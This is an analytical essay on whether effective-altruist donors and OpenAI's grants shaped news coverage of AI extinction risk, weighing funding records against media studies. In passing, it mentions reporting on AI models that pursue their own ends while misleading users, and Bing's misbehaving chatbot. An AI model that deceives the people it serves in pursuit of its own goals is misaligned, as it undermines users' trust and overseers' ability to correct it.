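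Reporters can write more about AI without writing more about extinction. The Examiner reviewed what the 2025 fellows published and found that AI safety and regulation were among their most frequent topics. Its examples include chatbots and self-harm, eating disorders, data security, deepfakes, cheating, bigotry in AI models and the energy that data centers use. Only one example, the tendency of some models to pursue their own ends while misleading users, is close to existential risk. The others are immediate problems of the kind Weiss-Blatt leaves out of her funding total, so by her distinction most of the Examiner's list is not evidence that donors are paying for alarm about extinction.

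The review's bigger problem is that it gives no counts and doesn't compare the fellows with other reporters. Reporters who cover AI write about deepfakes and self-harm regardless of who pays them. The Examiner even counts it against the fellows that those who write positive stories also write negative ones, though that mix seems ordinary for AI reporters. Its example is a fellow at the South China Morning Post who reported that AI had made a Chinese company's research more efficient and, days later, covered a study on the mental health effects of flattering chatbots.

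Semafor was more favorable. It found that fellows had produced "legitimately newsworthy scoops", and that some of their work was positive about AI or critical of both OpenAI and Anthropic. The criticism of Anthropic is informative because Semafor describes the company as aligned with effective altruists. But Semafor gives no numbers either. It also took on a fellow from the program in 2025 and ended the arrangement after several weeks without publishing any of the fellow's work.

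No published study appears to compare fellows' stories systematically with other AI stories in the same outlets. Researchers could do this without much difficulty. They could match each fellow's articles with pieces by staff reporters at the same outlet in the same months, then have people code the subjects, the sources quoted and the tone without seeing the bylines. An editor might assign a fellow to cover safety because the fellow had trained for it, so a difference in subjects could be partly the editor's doing. Assignments would be a less likely explanation for differences in how fellows and staff covered the same subject.

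Open Philanthropy has also funded a news outlet directly. In June 2025 it gave $1 million to The Argument, a center-left publication, for journalism on abundance, progress and economic growth. The Examiner notes that The Argument has since run pieces such as "We need to be able to sue AI companies" and a favorable review of a book that says AI companies are risking the destruction of the human race. This is weak evidence of influence, because the grant was for a different subject. The coverage may just reflect views on AI that the writers and their funder already shared.

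### Going easy on a funder

Evidence that reporters avoid criticizing a funder is the hardest kind to find, because it would consist of stories that don't exist. They do have incentives to avoid it, since a Tarbell placement can run for a second year, a former fellow can apply for a grant, and newsrooms can apply to the $10 million fund. An editor with an application pending might well postpone a critical investigation of Coefficient Giving, and nobody outside the newsroom would know.

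Criticism of Anthropic doesn't quite resolve this worry, since Anthropic isn't among Tarbell's recorded funders. Tough reporting by Tarbell fellows on Coefficient Giving, Tallinn or FLI would be much better evidence of independence. Neither Semafor nor the Examiner mentions any such reporting or says it looked for any.

When Semafor asked a leading thinker on ethics in nonprofit media about the Tarbell arrangement, the ethicist declined to comment because of ties to one of the organizations involved. Declining was honorable, but it deprived readers of an expert opinion.

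With trust in the media at a record low, Semafor's reporter advised editors to think twice before welcoming journalists whose salaries come from an outside organization "with an ideological point of view". Such funding could weaken trust even if every story is accurate. OpenAI publicly named no error in the NBC story, but it still turned the reporter's salary into news.

Disclosure on the original article would have removed most of that opening. Tarbell publishes a list of its funders, and its newsletter, Transformer, discloses in *Editorial standards and ethics* that Coefficient Giving provides most of the money. When another outlet runs a fellow's story, readers depend on that outlet to disclose the funding. In November 2026 the Poynter Institute, a journalism school, released a toolkit for a closely related problem, according to Editor & Publisher's *Poynter releases new conflict of interest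 guidelines for journalism funders*. The toolkit covers cases where a foundation's donors, staff or board members have ties to organizations that its grantees report on.

### OpenAI's grants and Weiss-Blatt's publisher

OpenAI itself has given US newsrooms $25 million in cash over the last few years, according to *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI* (Tofel, 2026). That is nearly as much as Tarbell's total recorded income since 2022, and Tofel says further one-off gifts make the real total considerably larger. The money comes through OpenAI's People First AI Fund, the American Journalism Project and the Lenfest Institute.

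Richard Tofel, who used to run the business side of ProPublica, is a useful source because he doesn't want newsrooms to vet their donors' politics. He discloses that the American Journalism Project and Lenfest have both been his consulting clients. He thinks OpenAI gives partly as marketing and perhaps to soften support for regulation. He also points out that the sums matter little to the company, which spent about as much on a single congressional primary in Manhattan as it has given newsrooms through Lenfest over several years.

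He trusts editors to stay independent, but he warns that bigger gifts bring a greater "temptation not to bite the hand offering it". He names no newsroom that has softened a story for OpenAI, so the evidence against OpenAI's money is about as thin as the evidence against Tarbell's. The main worry with OpenAI, which pays newsrooms to adopt AI, is that those newsrooms will go easy on the company. Tarbell pays for people to report on AI, so the worry is more about which people and subjects it funds.

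Tofel is less concerned about the fortunes that individuals will make from AI and give away, because he expects many donors with different motives. That reasoning doesn't apply to Tarbell, which depends on one grantmaker. He also says that newsrooms using an AI company's money for new tools or products should name the company, even when the money came through an intermediary. This advice is relevant to Tarbell because most readers wouldn't learn about Moskovitz or Tallinn from a note saying only that Tarbell supports a reporter.

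Weiss-Blatt's question about who pays also applies to her own work. In May 2024 the Abundance Institute published *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, by Weiss-Blatt, Adam Thierer and Taylor Barkley. Thierer is a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, and Barkley is the Abundance Institute's director of public policy. The three argue that extreme rhetoric about AI could lead policymakers to adopt strict rules that discourage useful innovation. Their paper includes a table showing who funded the groups behind the two open letters of 2023.

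The paper says that news coverage often fuels panic about AI, but its examples of extreme rhetoric are mostly essays and opinion columns by people such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, FLI's president Max Tegmark and The Wall Street Journal's Peggy Noonan. It blames the escalating headlines on outlets competing to make the most outlandish claim. Both points could hold even if no donor changed what a reporter wrote.

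By Weiss-Blatt's own rule, a journalist who quotes the paper should say that a policy institute published it and employs one of its authors, and should find out who funds that institute. She had already been making much the same argument in Techdirt for a year, so it would be unfair to assume that the institute bought her opinion. Its backing, if it had any effect, probably brought a view she already held to a wider audience. A fellowship does much the same for a reporter who was worried about AI before applying.

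## Did the money bring existential risk into mainstream coverage?

In 2023, when talk of extinction reached the front pages, effective altruist donors were paying very few reporters. Tarbell had five fellows that year, and Vox had paused the project funded by Bankman-Fried's grant. If the money did bring existential risk into mainstream coverage, it must have done so mainly by funding the people reporters quoted.

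### Who wrote the stories of 2023

Weiss-Blatt's history of that year in Techdirt includes five publications that can be checked for donors' involvement:

| 2023 | Publication | Author | Donors' part |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Conversation with Bing's chatbot, The New York Times | Kevin Roose, a columnist at the paper | None known |
| March | Open letter asking for a six-month pause | Future of Life Institute (FLI) | Funded the institute |
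| March | Essay in TIME calling for a shutdown | Eliezer Yudkowsky, an outside contributor | Funded his institute |
| May | Statement on the risk of extinction | Center for AI Safety | Gave over 90% of the center's funds |
| June | "The End of Humanity", TIME cover | TIME (she names no writers) | None known |

Roose's story about Microsoft's misbehaving chatbot, which wasn't about extinction, is the easiest to explain without donor funding. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, said a company would normally just fix such a bug and apologize to the customer, but this one became "one of the most-read stories in New York Times history".

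Funded journalism could most plausibly have played a part at TIME, where Tarbell placed three of its first five fellows. But Weiss-Blatt doesn't connect any of them with the June cover, and a new fellow is very unlikely to have decided what went on it.

The money made more difference to the two open letters. A short statement is easy to write, but someone has to collect the signatures and get it to The New York Times, and Open Philanthropy was paying for nearly all of the Center for AI Safety's work. Without the center, there would probably have been no joint statement that May. But the industry leaders who signed it might well have spoken up anyway, and reporters would presumably have listened to them individually.

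FLI's letter fits the funding explanation less well because most of FLI's known money came from Vitalik Buterin, not from the three main donors Weiss-Blatt identifies. She also says that many people who signed it didn't believe AI posed an existential risk and wanted to draw attention to other dangers.

Her other evidence is that people in the movement took credit. Robert Wiblin, a former head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, said that "AI extinction fears have largely won the public debate", and FLI's Max Tegmark celebrated the threat "going mainstream". They were well placed to know what their side had done, but campaigners tend to overrate their own influence.

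### Did coverage follow the money?

By Weiss-Blatt's count, effective altruists have been funding work on existential risk since 2014, nine years before the 2023 headlines. The largest gift in her total, FLI's cryptocurrency windfall, arrived in 2021, when newspaper coverage of AI was declining. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) counted articles about AI in The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal from 2010 to 2024, and found that the number peaked in 2019, declined, and then surged in 2023. Coders also analyzed 208 articles from July 2021 to June 2022 and found that they were cautious in tone and covered everyday uses more than speculative futures.

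ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 fits the timing much better. In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) collected 5,846 articles published by 18 popular English-language news sites in the six months before and after the release. Attention to AI rose tenfold. They also used software to label the kind of situation described in each of about 49,000 sentences. For a warning, for example, the labels covered who gave it and what it concerned. After the release, news stories linked AI more closely with danger and gave more space to experts and political leaders.

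Ryazanov and colleagues don't claim that ChatGPT caused this change in language. Their second period runs to the end of May 2023 and includes both open letters, so their comparison can't separate ChatGPT's effect from that of the campaigns.

Monthly figures help a little. Roe and Perkins (2023), in *‘What they’re not telling you about ChatGPT’*, collected 671 UK newspaper headlines about AI from 1 January to 30 May 2023:

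| January | February | March | April | May |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 133 | 127 | 178 | 195 |

The steepest rise came in February, when Microsoft and Google launched their chatbots and Roose published his conversation. FLI's letter didn't appear until 22 March. It may have contributed to the increase in April, but these figures cover all headlines about AI, not just those about extinction.

The timing doesn't rule out a role for donors. Organizations take years to build, and by the time ChatGPT made newsrooms want stories about AI, donors had already paid for spokespeople, arguments and survey figures that reporters could use immediately. On this account, the press became interested in AI because of ChatGPT, and the money partly explains why so much of the coverage was about extinction. This is the most plausible version of Weiss-Blatt's claim, and it fits all the figures above.

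The next year is harder for her to explain. In her Techdirt review of 2024, she raised her funding total to $1.6 billion but wrote that the panic had peaked and then fallen. She attributes the fall to a backlash against strict regulation, especially the European Union's AI Act and a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. If she is right, coverage became less alarmed because of politics, while the movement had as much money as ever. The comparison is rough, though, because her total is cumulative and she judges the level of panic by impression.

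### What researchers have measured

Weiss-Blatt's Freethink essay cites the UK headlines as evidence of alarm because just 13% of them were about positive uses of AI. But the other 87% were not all frightening. Roe and Perkins found that 37% of all the headlines were about impending danger, 26% simply explained the technology, and 11% were about its failures or misuse. The rest of the 87% were jokes, reporters' experiments with chatbots, or too unclear to classify.

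Their "danger" category is also broad. One of their three examples is a claim that AI will put a quarter of jobs at risk. The other two report warnings, one from Elon Musk about "annihilation" and one from the head of OpenAI, who was asking US senators for regulation.

Headlines about danger were common at newspapers where Tarbell had no fellows, making up 50% of the total at the Daily Star, 47% at The Times and 29% at the Daily Mail.

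The same fears appeared in other countries. João Magalhães and Rik Smit studied AI coverage in The New York Times, De Volkskrant in the Netherlands and Folha de S.Paulo in Brazil from June 2020 to September 2023. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, a summary of their article in the journal Digital Journalism, all three papers commonly compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate impacts. But the main theme was that AI is inevitable and its course is uncertain. Magalhães thinks this coverage served big technology companies, because it left little room for people who want to resist the technology altogether. Weiss-Blatt also criticizes the press, but for nearly opposite reasons.

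Older research also points to industry. Rasmus Nielsen, then director of the Reuters Institute, a journalism research center at Oxford, summarized it in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*. In a 2018 study of UK news, nearly 60% of articles about AI were tied to companies' products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. A review of 30 studies found that coverage was largely positive and focused on economics.

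Nielsen discusses Weiss-Blatt's work and accepts that some outlets play up the risk of extinction, but he thinks outlets more often report companies' claims uncritically. Most of his evidence predates ChatGPT, so it is of little use for judging coverage in 2023. It does show that reporters had been repeating companies' dramatic claims about AI for years, so donors didn't need to teach them to repeat such claims.

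Alarming coverage doesn't necessarily alarm readers. In *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?*, Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025) tested this in the Netherlands. They gathered 2,056 news articles about ChatGPT from January to October 2023 and used a language model to rate each sentence mentioning ChatGPT as negative, neutral or positive. They also surveyed Dutch adults repeatedly, starting with 2,216 people and ending with complete data for 750. They estimated how much coverage each person had seen, and how negative it was, from the outlets the person used and what those outlets had published in the previous four weeks.

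People who saw more coverage were more likely to learn that ChatGPT existed. The model predicted that 54% of people with high exposure would learn of it, compared with 45% with low exposure. But exposure had no detectable effect on how large or harmful people expected ChatGPT's impact on society to be. Over the year, the coverage didn't become more negative, and people's views became slightly more positive. This is decent evidence against a general panic about ChatGPT, but someone could find ChatGPT useful and still fear more powerful systems.

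A larger American study is less informative on this point. Rutgers' *Samuel and Colleagues Examine the Rise of AI Phobia* (2025) describes an analysis of nearly 70,000 headlines. The researchers blame the media's alarmist language for negative perceptions of AI. Headlines alone can't show what readers came to believe, so the researchers draw on earlier theory about how frightening headlines affect people.

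None of these studies tests whether donors' money affected the news, and they don't isolate existential risk well. Ryazanov and colleagues come closest, since they sampled sentences about danger from before and after ChatGPT's release and classified the threats described. Horvathova, in a master's dissertation at the London School of Economics, noted that research on AI in the media had neglected existential risk. A direct test would take the stories from 2023 that mention extinction and record whether each was prompted by a funded group's letter, a company's announcement, a scientist speaking alone or a new product. If funded groups prompted most of them, Weiss-Blatt would have a much stronger case.

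In her newsletter's review of ten studies, listed on Reletter, Weiss-Blatt makes a different complaint, that they miss organized activity among creators and influencers. Studies of newspapers do miss this activity. But the complaint moves her argument away from the press, and ControlAI bought its YouTube sponsorships years after the headlines of 2023.

Another issue of the newsletter, from spring 2026, opens with the claim that narratives about human extinction "failed to resonate with the public". If that is right, years of funding produced headlines without persuading many readers. This fits the Dutch results but contradicts David Sacks's claim that the movement manufactured the public's distrust of AI.

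### Other reasons extinction makes news

Before she wrote much about donors, Weiss-Blatt had a simpler explanation for the coverage, which didn't involve funders. On 1 March 2023, three weeks before FLI's letter, she predicted more stories about Skynet and Frankenstein's monster in *Overwhelmed By All The Generative AI Headlines?* (Weiss-Blatt, 2023), because the extremes give media outlets "interesting material". The prediction came true within months.

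The journalists Weiss-Blatt later interviewed agreed with her that threats attract readers, and editors could see this in their readership figures. The investor Ian Hogarth said his essay on "God-like AI" was the most-read story on the Financial Times website the day it came out. Competition then intensified the coverage. The Center for Data Innovation (2023), a think tank that wanted lawmakers to hold off on regulating generative AI, described coverage of a panic as "a game of one-upmanship". A study in Columbia Journalism Review of early ChatGPT coverage also blamed the pursuit of web traffic and reporters' lack of time.

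Readers always like bad news, though, so this can't explain why they got stories about extinction in particular. Early articles about ChatGPT were mostly about copyright and students cheating, which are also bad news. Science fiction helps explain the choice, because reporters don't have to describe a machine uprising to anyone who has seen *The Terminator*. But it doesn't explain the timing, since that film came out in 1984 and for decades newspapers didn't treat its plot as a serious possibility.

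By 2023 the idea had become respectable, and Weiss-Blatt's account of the movement is strongest on this point. In Freethink she quotes the journalist Tom Chivers, who wrote in a book about the rationalists that they took a "niche, practically dystopian-science-fiction idea" and made people take it seriously. Chivers is an independent writer, and he credits the movement with real influence. But he describes it as persuading people, and he doesn't mention grants in the passage she quotes.

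Eminent scientists made the idea respectable too. A reader commenting on Weiss-Blatt's 2023 review complained that she had left out a founder of the field who quit Google to warn people. The reader evidently meant Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, who left the company that May. *High Anx-AI-ety*, a recap of the year by the education company DeepLearning.AI, also mentions "soul searching by prominent researchers". Newspapers would have covered Hinton's departure even if no one had funded a campaign about existential risk.

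Company heads were just as prominent. On a blog page that includes *The AI Dilemma’s Panic-as-a-Business* (2023), Weiss-Blatt put OpenAI's Sam Altman first in a list of "AI Doomers" whom the mass media promote. At the time, she thought he was advertising his products. AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that studies automated decision-making, is among the critics who think the industry itself promotes talk of extinction. The usual reasoning is that a company gains attention and prestige if its product sounds powerful enough to end the world, and that talk of a distant catastrophe distracts from the harm its products do now.

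This theory could explain the coverage without philanthropic funding, and it fits the evidence that reporters rely heavily on industry sources. It does not easily explain why some executives ask for limits that would cost them money, unless the limits would hurt their competitors more.

### Warnings from inside the companies

By 2026, some of the most newsworthy warnings came from the AI companies. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis backed the call. In November, Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* to let the government block risky training runs, though he opposes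 a general pause.

These people earn their living by building the technology and don't depend on grants from Moskovitz or Tallinn. Reporters quote them because of their jobs, so philanthropy can't be the direct reason their warnings make the news, though it plausibly was for the Center for AI Safety's statement. Even Sacks has changed his explanation. In 2025 he blamed the donors' organizations, but according to Axios he called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", a charge that the companies are acting in their own interest.

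Weiss-Blatt's latest Techdirt article dates from April 2026, before any of this. She would probably answer that the movement had already shaped what these executives believe. The Freethink essay offers some support for this, quoting Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, as saying that the leaders of at least four of the five biggest AI companies "have clearly been heavily influenced by ideas from LessWrong".

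Habryka says that DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg was an early poster on LessWrong and credited Yudkowsky for his decision to work on human-level AI. Habryka also says that OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever attended a rationalist workshop in 2015, and that many of Anthropic's leaders read the forum or write for it. Habryka has an obvious interest in making LessWrong sound important, but the people concerned could easily deny claims this specific.

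They show the influence of ideas much more clearly than that of money. Legg co-founded DeepMind in 2010, four years before Weiss-Blatt's funding count begins, and anyone can read a free forum. Donors may have helped by paying for workshops and conferences, but she doesn't trace any executive's change of mind to a grant. The executives may also be worried about what they have seen their own systems do.

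Tallinn and Moskovitz both invested in one of these companies, Anthropic, in its first large funding round in 2021, which Tallinn led. Weiss-Blatt's totals leave out these share purchases because they count only grants and donations.
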